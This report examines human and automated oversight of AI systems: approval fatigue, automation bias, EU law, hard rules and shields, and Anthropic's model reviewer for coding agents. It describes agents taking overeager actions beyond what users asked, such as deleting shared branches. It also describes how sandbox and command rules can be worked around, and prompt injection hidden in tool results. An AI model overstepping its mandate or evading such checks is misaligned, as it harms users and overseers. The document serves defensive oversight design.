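In Anthropic's count, the model reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused six that the model reviewer allowed. The other two cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

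| | Model reviewer blocked | Model reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the model reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the model reviewer alone. Testers caught only 5% of the commands that the model reviewer missed, well below their average of 13.6%, so the commands that were hard for the model seem to have been hard for people too. An organisation that relies on a tired human as an independent second check is probably getting very little extra protection.

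There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to explain why it was making the model reviewer the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer who could lose a month of her own work has more reason to read the prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. A reviewer who refused everything would have caught 100%, and the article gives no false-block rate for the testers or the model reviewer in this experiment.

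The decline over a session also has two possible explanations. People may read less carefully as requests pile up (approval fatigue), or the late group may have contained more careless people from the start, because testers who click through prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized how late each tester saw the dangerous command.

None of this easily explains a gap of 75 percentage points. Evidence from real work is weaker but consistent. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the model reviewer. Users had chosen their own modes, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The programmer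 Simon Willison accepts that approval fatigue is real, though he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about security. Commenting on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) also points out that a model reviewer that stops 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through.

### Single prompts and whole plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate is weak evidence by itself that people approve without reading, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence.

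Many users also avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have used the setting that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. If a company asks for approval too often, its system may therefore end up in supervised execution, though the company never chose that mode and has no model reviewing actions in the person's place.

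Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. The difference from permission prompts is striking because the software and the population of users are the same. Rejecting a plan doesn't interrupt any work. The plan also describes the work as a whole, so users can compare it with what they wanted, which they know independently of the agent. A permission prompt shows one technical command in the middle of a task, often with no obvious connection to the goal.

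But the 39% measures how often users reject plans, and nobody knows how often they catch errors. Users presumably reject many plans because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic did not plant dangerous steps in plans to see who would find them. Plans also leave out detail, so a user who approves "remove the old test files" has not approved the specific command that later deletes the wrong folder.

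The comparison still supports asking people about purposes and limits, and leaving most individual steps to automatic checks. The pricing manager could approve one plan instead of sixty prices. The plan could cut prices of slow-selling appliances by up to 8% this week, but never below cost, with hard rules enforcing both limits. She would see an individual price only if it fell outside the plan or the shop couldn't easily reverse it. Anthropic similarly recommends that people using its product still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

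### When the advice is wrong

Developers who click through prompts may not care very much, but pilots have better reasons to pay attention. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested how 27 commercial pilots responded to ice on their aircraft, with and without an automated aid. Ice can build up on the wings or on the tail, and the two call for different responses. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended what to do.

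*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a test in which each pilot flew 20 approaches in a simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tail and four had none. The aid was right 70% of the time. The stall rate was 30% without the aid, 18% when its information was accurate and 89% when it was inaccurate. Many pilots followed the aid when it was wrong, although they could feel the true condition of the aircraft through their seats and controls.

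If those stall rates applied to every approach, an aid that is right 70% of the time would lead to a stall in about 39% of cases, compared with 30% with no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without it. This rough calculation shows why a buyer can't judge a recommendation system by how much it helps when it is right.

Wrong information was most harmful on command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A pilot who reads the status message "ice on the tail" still has to work out a response, and may notice that the diagnosis doesn't match what she feels, but a pilot who reads a command can skip that step. Sarter and Schroeder therefore preferred status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues allow an exception for emergencies such as a stall, where a pilot may need to respond immediately, even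 if the action is sometimes wrong.

Manzey and colleagues, however, found that automation bias occurred independently of how much the aid did. They gave engineering students one of three aids. The first only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out those actions once the student confirmed them, as in approval mode. Perhaps the bias appeared with all three because each began with a diagnosis, and a student who accepts a wrong diagnosis will probably take the wrong action whether the student or the aid plans it. A status display protects against bad recommendations but does little when the status it shows is wrong.

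The same pattern appears with modern AI and expert users. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were much less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% with right suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones.

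Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

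The 14 points are an average over all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the doctors lost about 28 points on each of those. Consulting the AI was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that only about 70% of participants consulted it, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been even larger. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better by themselves.

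*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes an experiment with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy below the level without any AI. The review also reports that people defer more as the advice gets harder to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of this bias vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

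### Whether the pair beats its better half

Organisations often defend recommendation mode by saying that a person and an AI together will outperform either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is recommendation mode.

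The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, combinations of people and systems did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23.

The combination's performance depends largely on whether people or the AI are better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One research team ran the same design on different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate each time. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was four percentage points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

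The kind of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as they do when approving or refusing a payment. Combinations gained 0.19 in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, but this gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

This finding weakens the case for keeping a person in charge of decisions that software makes better than people do. Approval may still be useful for rare, serious errors, because the studies mostly measured average performance. A check can lower accuracy and still stop most harmful actions, as the selective check on the shop's prices did. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that laboratory tasks may not represent the way organisations use AI.

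More recent medical trials have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used an AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone. If systems keep improving, AI should outperform people more often, and requiring human approval will then need a better justification than average accuracy.

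### When a recommendation is already a decision

If a person nearly always follows a recommendation, the software has in effect made the decision. European law came to recognise this through a case about a refused loan. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The person must also have safeguards, such as the right to demand human intervention and to contest the decision.

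SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the details secret and said that its business partners made the decisions. On that view, the score was only a recommendation and Article 22 didn't apply to it.

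The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. They relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. They also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation of the score, and the bank couldn't give her one because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

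The CJEU looked at what people do with a recommendation and gave little weight to who formally decides. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a clerk who passes on the software's answer. The court set no percentage at which a recommendation becomes a decision, and did not have to assess how thorough a clerk's own review must be.

To show that its staff really decide, a bank needs cases in which a reviewer used other relevant information to change the outcome. A low rate of agreement with the score isn't enough, because staff might be overruling it at random. The bank also needs to keep measuring, because the score's influence on staff can change. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back.

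The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that this would move away from the general ban on fully automated decisions. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in its analysis *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change by the spring of 2026. If that version is adopted, the court's reading will remain in force.

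Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for many systems, including those for credit assessment and employment. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

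Neither law specifies a minimum catch rate. A company could meet the literal requirements of Article 14 with a clear display, a trained reviewer and an override button, and its reviewer might still miss 86% of the errors. The GDPR's test legally covers only decisions about people, but the same reasoning is useful for a price list or a shell command. A manager who has accepted the last 900 prices without a change is running something close to a delayed form of supervised execution.

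### Raising the catch rate

The easiest improvement is to ask for approval less often, so that reviewers have more time for each request and tire less. An organisation can group small steps into a single plan for approval and keep individual approval for cases such as payments to new suppliers. The remaining requests should also show the evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research on human reliance and reports that explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but that they help when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. Seeing the original invoice beside the proposed amount helps a payment reviewer more than a fluent paragraph about why the amount is right.

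A warning about a particular case can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, published in June 2026, followed up the trial in Pakistan. In the new trial, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial tested the two cues together, so their separate effects are unknown. Vaccaro and colleagues found no average benefit from showing an AI's confidence, but the ratings in this trial came from other models, which may not share ChatGPT's mistakes.

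Some proposals add a formal step without making people check more carefully. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends, among other measures, that pathologists explicitly confirm an AI's recommendation before it enters the medical record. This makes it clear who is responsible. But permission prompts also require explicit confirmation, and most of Anthropic's testers confirmed a dangerous command.

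Asking for the person's judgement before showing the advice is more demanding. The pricing manager would enter £145 before the screen showed her the optimiser's £13.90. The software can then compare the two numbers and alert her to the difference, so she doesn't have to notice the problem herself. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this kind of procedure reduces over-reliance. The procedure also produces the same independent comparison as observation mode, and it gives the reviewer practice in a skill she might otherwise lose.

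A reviewer who judges each case before seeing the system's recommendation does the whole job herself, which removes most of the labour saving. This method therefore suits a small number of important decisions, or a random sample of ordinary ones. Its benefit may also not be visible in average performance. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved both when the AI gave the first opinion and when it gave the second.

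An organisation can measure the catch rate directly by planting known errors in the reviewer's queue, as Anthropic's vendor did, and making sure that approving them has no effect. If a reviewer catches 20 of 40 planted errors, her true rate is probably between about 35% and 65%. That estimate is imprecise, but it distinguishes her from a reviewer who catches 14%, and the organisation can use it in the cost formula.

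The tests may also improve the reviewer. Manzey and colleagues found that people who had seen an aid fail during training were less likely to accept its diagnoses unchecked, and that one failure had more effect than a run of successes. Beck and colleagues found no such benefit. Workers who saw three wrong figures at the start later caught no more errors than workers who saw three correct ones. One possible reason is that people learn nothing from errors they overlook. Organisations should therefore tell reviewers afterwards which planted errors they missed.

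The kinds of errors planted matter as much as their number. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study would have scored well on a test containing only wrong digits and badly on a test of the rules. If a shop plants only misplaced decimal points, it will measure only how well its manager catches those. It should also plant a plausible price based on last month's costs and a discount that breaks an agreement with a supplier. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, they may also make the manager unusually alert, and the measured catch rate will then be too high for an ordinary day.

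## Hard rules: what they guarantee and what they leave open

A price database that rejects any price below purchase cost will block the £13.90 dehumidifier price every time, however many proposals came before it. None of the human reviewers in the experiments above were that consistent. But the rule blocks only what the organisation chose to prohibit, so it lets through a £400 price for the dehumidifier, a discount that breaks a supplier agreement, and every other error that leaves the price above cost.

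### The main forms

The simplest hard rule is a list of permitted actions. If the shop's optimiser can only call the function that changes a product's price, it can't alter the delivery fee. A list of forbidden actions gives less protection, because it leaves out whatever its writer didn't think of.

Numerical limits restrict the size of each action, while rate and budget caps restrict the number of actions or their total over a period. The purchasing agent that placed forty inflated orders had a limit of 50,000 rupees per order but no limit on the total. A monthly budget of 500,000 rupees would have stopped it after ten maximum-size orders.

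A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can reach only certain files, websites and system functions. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents in a sandbox. The agents could connect to their own provider and 205 listed internet domains, could write to only a few folders, and had no administrator rights. The operating system applied the same limits to any program an agent started.

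Something outside the optimiser, such as the price database, the payment service or the operating system, has to enforce the limit. Product labels can be misleading. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, Claude Code's "hard deny" list consists of ordinary English sentences for the model reviewer to interpret, so its entries are not hard rules by this report's definition. The product also has deny rules that block a matching command before it reaches the model reviewer. If administrators set these rules centrally, developers can't override them.

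### Shields

Refusing an action is not enough when doing nothing is also dangerous. A car heading for a cliff has to start braking well before the edge. A shield is a hard rule that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues designed shields for software that learns by trial and error to collect a reward. One version gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. Another lets the learner choose freely and substitutes a safe action only if the choice is unsafe.

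One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, and up to one litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, so a rule that closed it at 99 litres could act too late. If the valve opens at 94 litres, six litres may flow in and fill the tank before the valve can close, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres.

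The software works out such limits in advance by treating the problem as a game against the environment. It starts with all the states that satisfy the safety requirements. It then removes every state in which the environment could force a violation whatever the system did next, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining set, *W*, contains the states from which the system can stay safe indefinitely. In state *s*, the shield permits the actions

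*A*(*s*) = { *a* : every possible next state after *a* is in *W* }

As long as the system is in *W*, the shield always permits at least one action. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, because it forbids only actions that could lead to an unavoidable violation. *Follow the STARs* (2025) explains that shields treat the controller as a black box, so engineers can put a shield around an optimiser whose workings they don't understand.

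The designer still needs a safe action to fall back on. In the train examples in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), that action is braking with maximum force, which the shield always allows. The shop can usually fall back on yesterday's price. But if the supplier now charges more than that, keeping yesterday's price would break the rule against selling at a loss, and the shield would have to take the product off sale.

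### What the guarantee covers

A hard rule is guaranteed to prevent the event it prohibits only if its information is correct and its assumptions about the world hold. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues likewise applies only where the environment behaves as the model allows. If the tank's inflow could reach three litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add nine litres and make the tank overflow, even with the shield working as designed.

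Ordinary rules depend on their data in the same way. Suppose a supplier raises the cost of a dehumidifier from £120 to £144 and nobody updates the database. The rule against selling below cost will still allow a price of £139, and the shop will lose £5 on every sale.

A rule also has to describe the harm in terms that a machine can test, and such descriptions often miss something. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that requires human approval for any command beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository. The rule will not match the same command if an agent puts an option between the two words. In the sandbox that Davidovich and colleagues built, agents could not change the system's files but could still read them, including any secrets they contained. The network list restricted where agents could download from, but not what they downloaded. When it blocked the usual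 source of some statistical software, an agent could get the same packages from a permitted site.

A rule can therefore stop every action it forbids and still have a high miss rate. If three of the shop's ten harmful price changes set a price below cost, the price floor will stop those three and let the other seven through, a miss rate of 70%.

### Why optimisers end up at the limit

A cautious manager who may raise a price by up to 5% will often raise it by less. An optimiser will use the whole 5% whenever that scores best. Suppose a dehumidifier costs the shop £100 and weekly sales are 240 − *p* at a price of *p* pounds. The weekly profit is then

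(*p* − 100)(240 − *p*)

which is highest at £170. If the current price is £149 and the shop limits each daily rise to 5%, the highest permitted price is £156.45. Profit increases all the way from £149 to £170, so the optimiser will choose exactly £156.45. In general, if the best solution lies beyond a limit and the objective improves steadily on the way to it, the best permitted solution is on the limit. If the most profitable price were £152, the optimiser would choose £152 and the limit would have no effect.

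Raising the limit by £1 would add about £26 to the weekly profit. This figure, which economists call the shadow price, measures what the limit costs the shop and roughly how much the optimiser could gain by getting around it. Because the optimiser may choose the limit every day, the shop should set it at a value it would be happy with every day.

Repeated small steps can also add up to a large change. Suppose a rival runs out of stock and the optimiser's forecasts now favour much higher prices. It raises the price by 5% a day, and after ten days the price has grown by a factor of

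1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

The dehumidifier now costs about £243, a rise of 63%, although no single change broke the rule. The shop could limit the ten-day rise to 10% by tightening the daily cap to 0.96%, but this would also block ordinary price changes of 2% or 3%.

A cumulative cap solves the problem more directly. The shop could keep the daily cap and add a rule that no price may be more than 10% above its lowest level in the past 30 days. The price would then rise to £156.45 on the first day and stop at £163.90 on the second. Rises can still compound under this cap, and twelve rises of 10% would more than triple the price in about a year, so the shop also needs a fixed ceiling that only the manager can raise.

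Harms left out of both the objective and the rules don't affect the optimiser's choices. Suppose the optimiser can also set how long customers have to return a product. If cutting this period from 30 days to seven adds 10p to the weekly profit, the optimiser will cut it, regardless of how many customers are left with dehumidifiers they don't want. Capping the price makes such changes more likely, because the optimiser can then increase profit only through the settings that are still unrestricted.

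This argument is mainly mathematical, but coding agents behave in a similar way. Davidovich and colleagues found that restrictions raised the share of runs that stopped early only from 2.4% to 2.7%. They also ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest restrictions and read all 200 records. Workarounds, such as building a tool from source code after a download failed, accounted for almost all of the extra cost. Nobody had told the agents about the security policy, and they saw only that certain operations failed, so they were not necessarily trying to defeat it.

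A shield can also hide unsafe behaviour that an optimiser has learned. When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer can either penalise the optimiser or give it the reward that the safe replacement earned. Alshiekh and colleagues note that giving the reward can make unsafe choices part of the optimiser's best strategy, because the shield replaces each one with a safe action. Penalising the optimiser doesn't guarantee that it will stop making such choices. The shield must therefore stay on after training, and years without an accident are not evidence that the optimiser would be safe without it. How often the shield intervenes is more informative.

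### What strictness costs

Restrictions also prevent useful work. Of the 89 tasks that Davidovich and colleagues used, seven became impossible under the strictest policy because they required a forbidden action. On the other 82, the average success rate of twelve models fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Across all the tasks, running costs rose by between 16% and 167%, depending on the model. The study did not measure how many attacks or accidents the restrictions would prevent, so it can't show whether the restrictions are worthwhile.

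Hospitals have more experience with strict rules and have tested some of them on people. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial that began in August 2006 at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take both. The ordering software stopped half of the 1,971 clinicians from prescribing either drug to a patient taking the other. These clinicians could get past the block only by phoning the pharmacy or stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The other clinicians followed the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them.

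The near-total block was very effective at changing prescriptions. After 57% of the 194 alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of 148 similar orders in the other group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined.

But the block also interfered with the treatment of four patients. One received a necessary antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, didn't receive a preventive antibiotic. Two others had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and one by three. Their records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. The hospital's ethics board, which had at first questioned whether withholding the alert from half of the clinicians was ethical, ended the trial early.

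The alerts involved 52 patients, so the block delayed or prevented treatment for about one in 13 of them. The software could detect a dangerous pair of drugs but not how urgently the patient needed them. Withholding a drug is also not a safe fallback, unlike keeping yesterday's price, which usually is. The trial gave some evidence about false blocks, but the researchers did not count the bleeds that the alert prevented, which are the losses avoided in the cost formula. The trial therefore doesn't show that the alert did more harm than good.

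Later reviews are more favourable to hard stops, which prevent an action unless a third party overrides them. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a Yale review of 32 articles. In three of four direct comparisons, hard stops worked better than soft stops, which let the user continue after giving a reason. No study compared how often the two kinds led to harm. Clinicians in one study got around a hard stop by avoiding the form that contained it, and researchers in another suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered one.

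There are many studies of prescribing alerts in general, but the evidence is weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, most of which failed to meet its quality criteria. Prescribing improved in 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies but in only eight of the 13 randomised trials, which suggests that the weaker designs overstate the benefit. A US government review, AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, found that studies generally measured either benefits or harms but not both, which makes the net benefit hard to estimate.

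Hard stops seem to work better when the blocked action can wait or someone can approve an exception. *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing* (Doughman, Weber and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wanted fewer unnecessary tests for a gut infection. A warning message had no effect, so the hospital blocked the tests unless a specialist approved an exception. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* reports that a hard stop reduced such testing, with no reported harm from delays. Recorded infections also fell, partly because a hospital that tests fewer patients finds fewer cases.

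### How exceptions erode a rule

People who run into a strict rule many times a day tend to make exceptions to it. In Claude Code, for example, developers can write rules that let certain commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually added such a rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

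Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. In practice the two are almost the same, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or run other commands. The article doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had added a rule, so the share of all active users with almost no restriction was either 48% or about 24%.

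Each exception probably seemed reasonable when the developer made it. A developer who has approved thirty harmless Python scripts in a morning may avoid further prompts by allowing all Python scripts, including those the agent hasn't written yet. Unless someone removes old exceptions, the set of permitted actions can only grow. Even narrow exceptions can permit too much. Anthropic warns that a rule for a harmless command may also approve a destructive option that the rule's author didn't anticipate.

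When the model reviewer is on, Claude Code ignores the broadest exceptions, but they apply again when the developer switches to another mode. The setup tool also offers to delete them. An organisation that relies on hard rules should therefore check the exceptions as well as the rules, and measure what share of actions passes through an exception, because the written rules don't describe how the system treats those actions.

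### Writing, testing and retiring a rule

The person writing a rule should start with the harm to prevent. A shop might decide that no customer should pay much more for an appliance than someone paid last month. It then needs a quantity it can check using its price database, such as the increase over the lowest price in the past 30 days, and someone to keep the data correct. It also has to decide what happens when the rule blocks a price change, and who can grant an exception quickly. Each exception should name the product and the new limit, and expire on a set date.

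A rule should be stricter when the harm it is meant to prevent is more severe. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital clinicians were more willing to accept interruptions and false alarms when the danger was serious. For minor harms, a warning or a later review may be enough.

Before the rule takes effect, the shop can apply it to last year's price changes and count how many good and bad changes it would have stopped. This estimates the false-block rate and the catch rate, but it doesn't show how the optimiser will respond to the rule. The shop should also simulate several months of the optimiser working under the rule. This would reveal the 63% rise, which a test of single price changes would miss.

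The shop then has to test the enforcement. Before every run, Davidovich and colleagues attempted forbidden actions directly, tried to bypass the restrictions (for example, by starting another program), and checked that permitted actions still worked. If a required test failed, the run did not start. The shop could try to set a price of £13.90 on the normal screen, try again through a bulk upload, and confirm that an ordinary change to £145 goes through.

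Rules also need regular review, because a rule that once worked can stop working well even if nobody edits it. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all the times that staff overrode an alert. Overrides of one alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic, but the clinic had recently stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The clinic expects whoever requests a new alert to report on its value within three months.

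The shop could review its rules at the same interval, and also whenever suppliers' terms, the law or the optimiser's powers change. If staff keep granting the same exception, the shop should probably rewrite the rule to include it. A rule that has never blocked anything may still protect against a rare disaster, so the shop should not delete it for that reason alone. The shop should retire a rule when the harm it guards against can no longer happen or another rule prevents it, then repeat the enforcement tests to confirm that the forbidden price is still rejected.

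## Model reviewers: how they work and what they miss

Some actions are harmful only because nobody asked for them. One user told Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A hard rule against deleting shared branches would have prevented this, but it would also block users who want shared branches deleted. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the action with the request, which is what a model reviewer does.

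*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (John Hughes, Anthropic, March 2026) describes a model reviewer that replaces most permission prompts in auto mode, so the agent works in supervised execution. Anthropic tuned the reviewer to catch overeager actions, where an agent goes further than the user wanted in order to finish the task, and honest mistakes, such as mistaking a shared database for a private test copy. The reviewer may also stop an agent that follows an attacker's instructions or pursues a goal of its own, because it judges the action regardless of the cause.

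### From proposal to verdict

Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions run immediately. Commands that match one of the user's own narrow exceptions also run immediately. Edits to files inside the project folder skip the reviewer too. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

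The reviewer (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March) starts with a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. An action that passes the filter runs at once. If the filter flags an action, the same model rereads the same record, reasons step by step and gives a final verdict. Most actions pass, so the slow and expensive reasoning is rarely needed.

Both stages apply more than twenty blocking rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review on shared systems. The reviewer has to judge an action by what it would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer judges the script's contents. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, some prohibitions hold whatever the user wants, while others can be overridden by a listed exception or by a user who has described the exact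 action.

After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in one session, the software stops the agent and brings in a person. The March design ended the run if nobody was available. By late November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, an unattended agent instead continued without the blocked action, so repeated denials no longer stop an unattended run.

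### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could write a persuasive but false argument, for example that the user had implicitly approved the action.

Anthropic also removes tool results, such as the text of a web page or the output of a command, from the reviewer's input because attackers can hide instructions there. If a file contains an instruction to send the agent's passwords to a web address "for validation", the reviewer sees only the agent's attempt to send them to a stranger, which is reason enough to block it. A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

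Because the reviewer doesn't see tool results, it can't check some of the facts behind an action. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job on a shared computer and the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't determine who owns the job or whether the agent looked up that name or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation after trying the alternatives. When the reviewer also saw the agent's explanations and the tool results, it performed worse on overeager actions. When it saw only the actions, it missed the fewest overeager ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

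When an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, it becomes harder to trace what the user consented to. The second agent receives the task as if a user had written it, so everything it does to complete the task looks authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still visible. It checks again when the second agent returns the work, in case that agent read something malicious while doing it.

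### Errors at each stage

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False-block rate, real tool calls | Miss rate, real overeager actions | Miss rate, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage sees only what the filter has flagged. It can release those actions but can't block any others, so it can only lower the false-block rate and raise the miss rate. If *f*₁ and *m*₁ are the filter's two error rates, and *f*₂ and *m*₂ are those of the reasoning stage on flagged actions, then

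*f* = *f*₁ · *f*₂

*m* = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) · *m*₂

Solving these with Anthropic's figures gives *f*₂ of about 5% and *m*₂ of about 11%. The reasoning stage therefore releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter flagged and about 11% of the overeager ones.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common harmful actions are. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the reasoning stage prevents about 810 false blocks per 10,000 actions and lets through about one more harmful action. If one in 20 is harmful, it prevents about 770 false blocks and lets through 52 more harmful actions, or one for every 15 false blocks prevented. A system that proposes many harmful actions might do better with the strict filter alone.

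For most users, the low false-block rate matters because it keeps the agent working. In the formula for reviews, *B* is the loss from wrongly blocking a good action. This loss is usually small here because the agent is told the reason and tries another way. Anthropic puts it at a single retry. But an agent would reach the limit of twenty denials after about 235 harmless actions at a false-block rate of 8.5%, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

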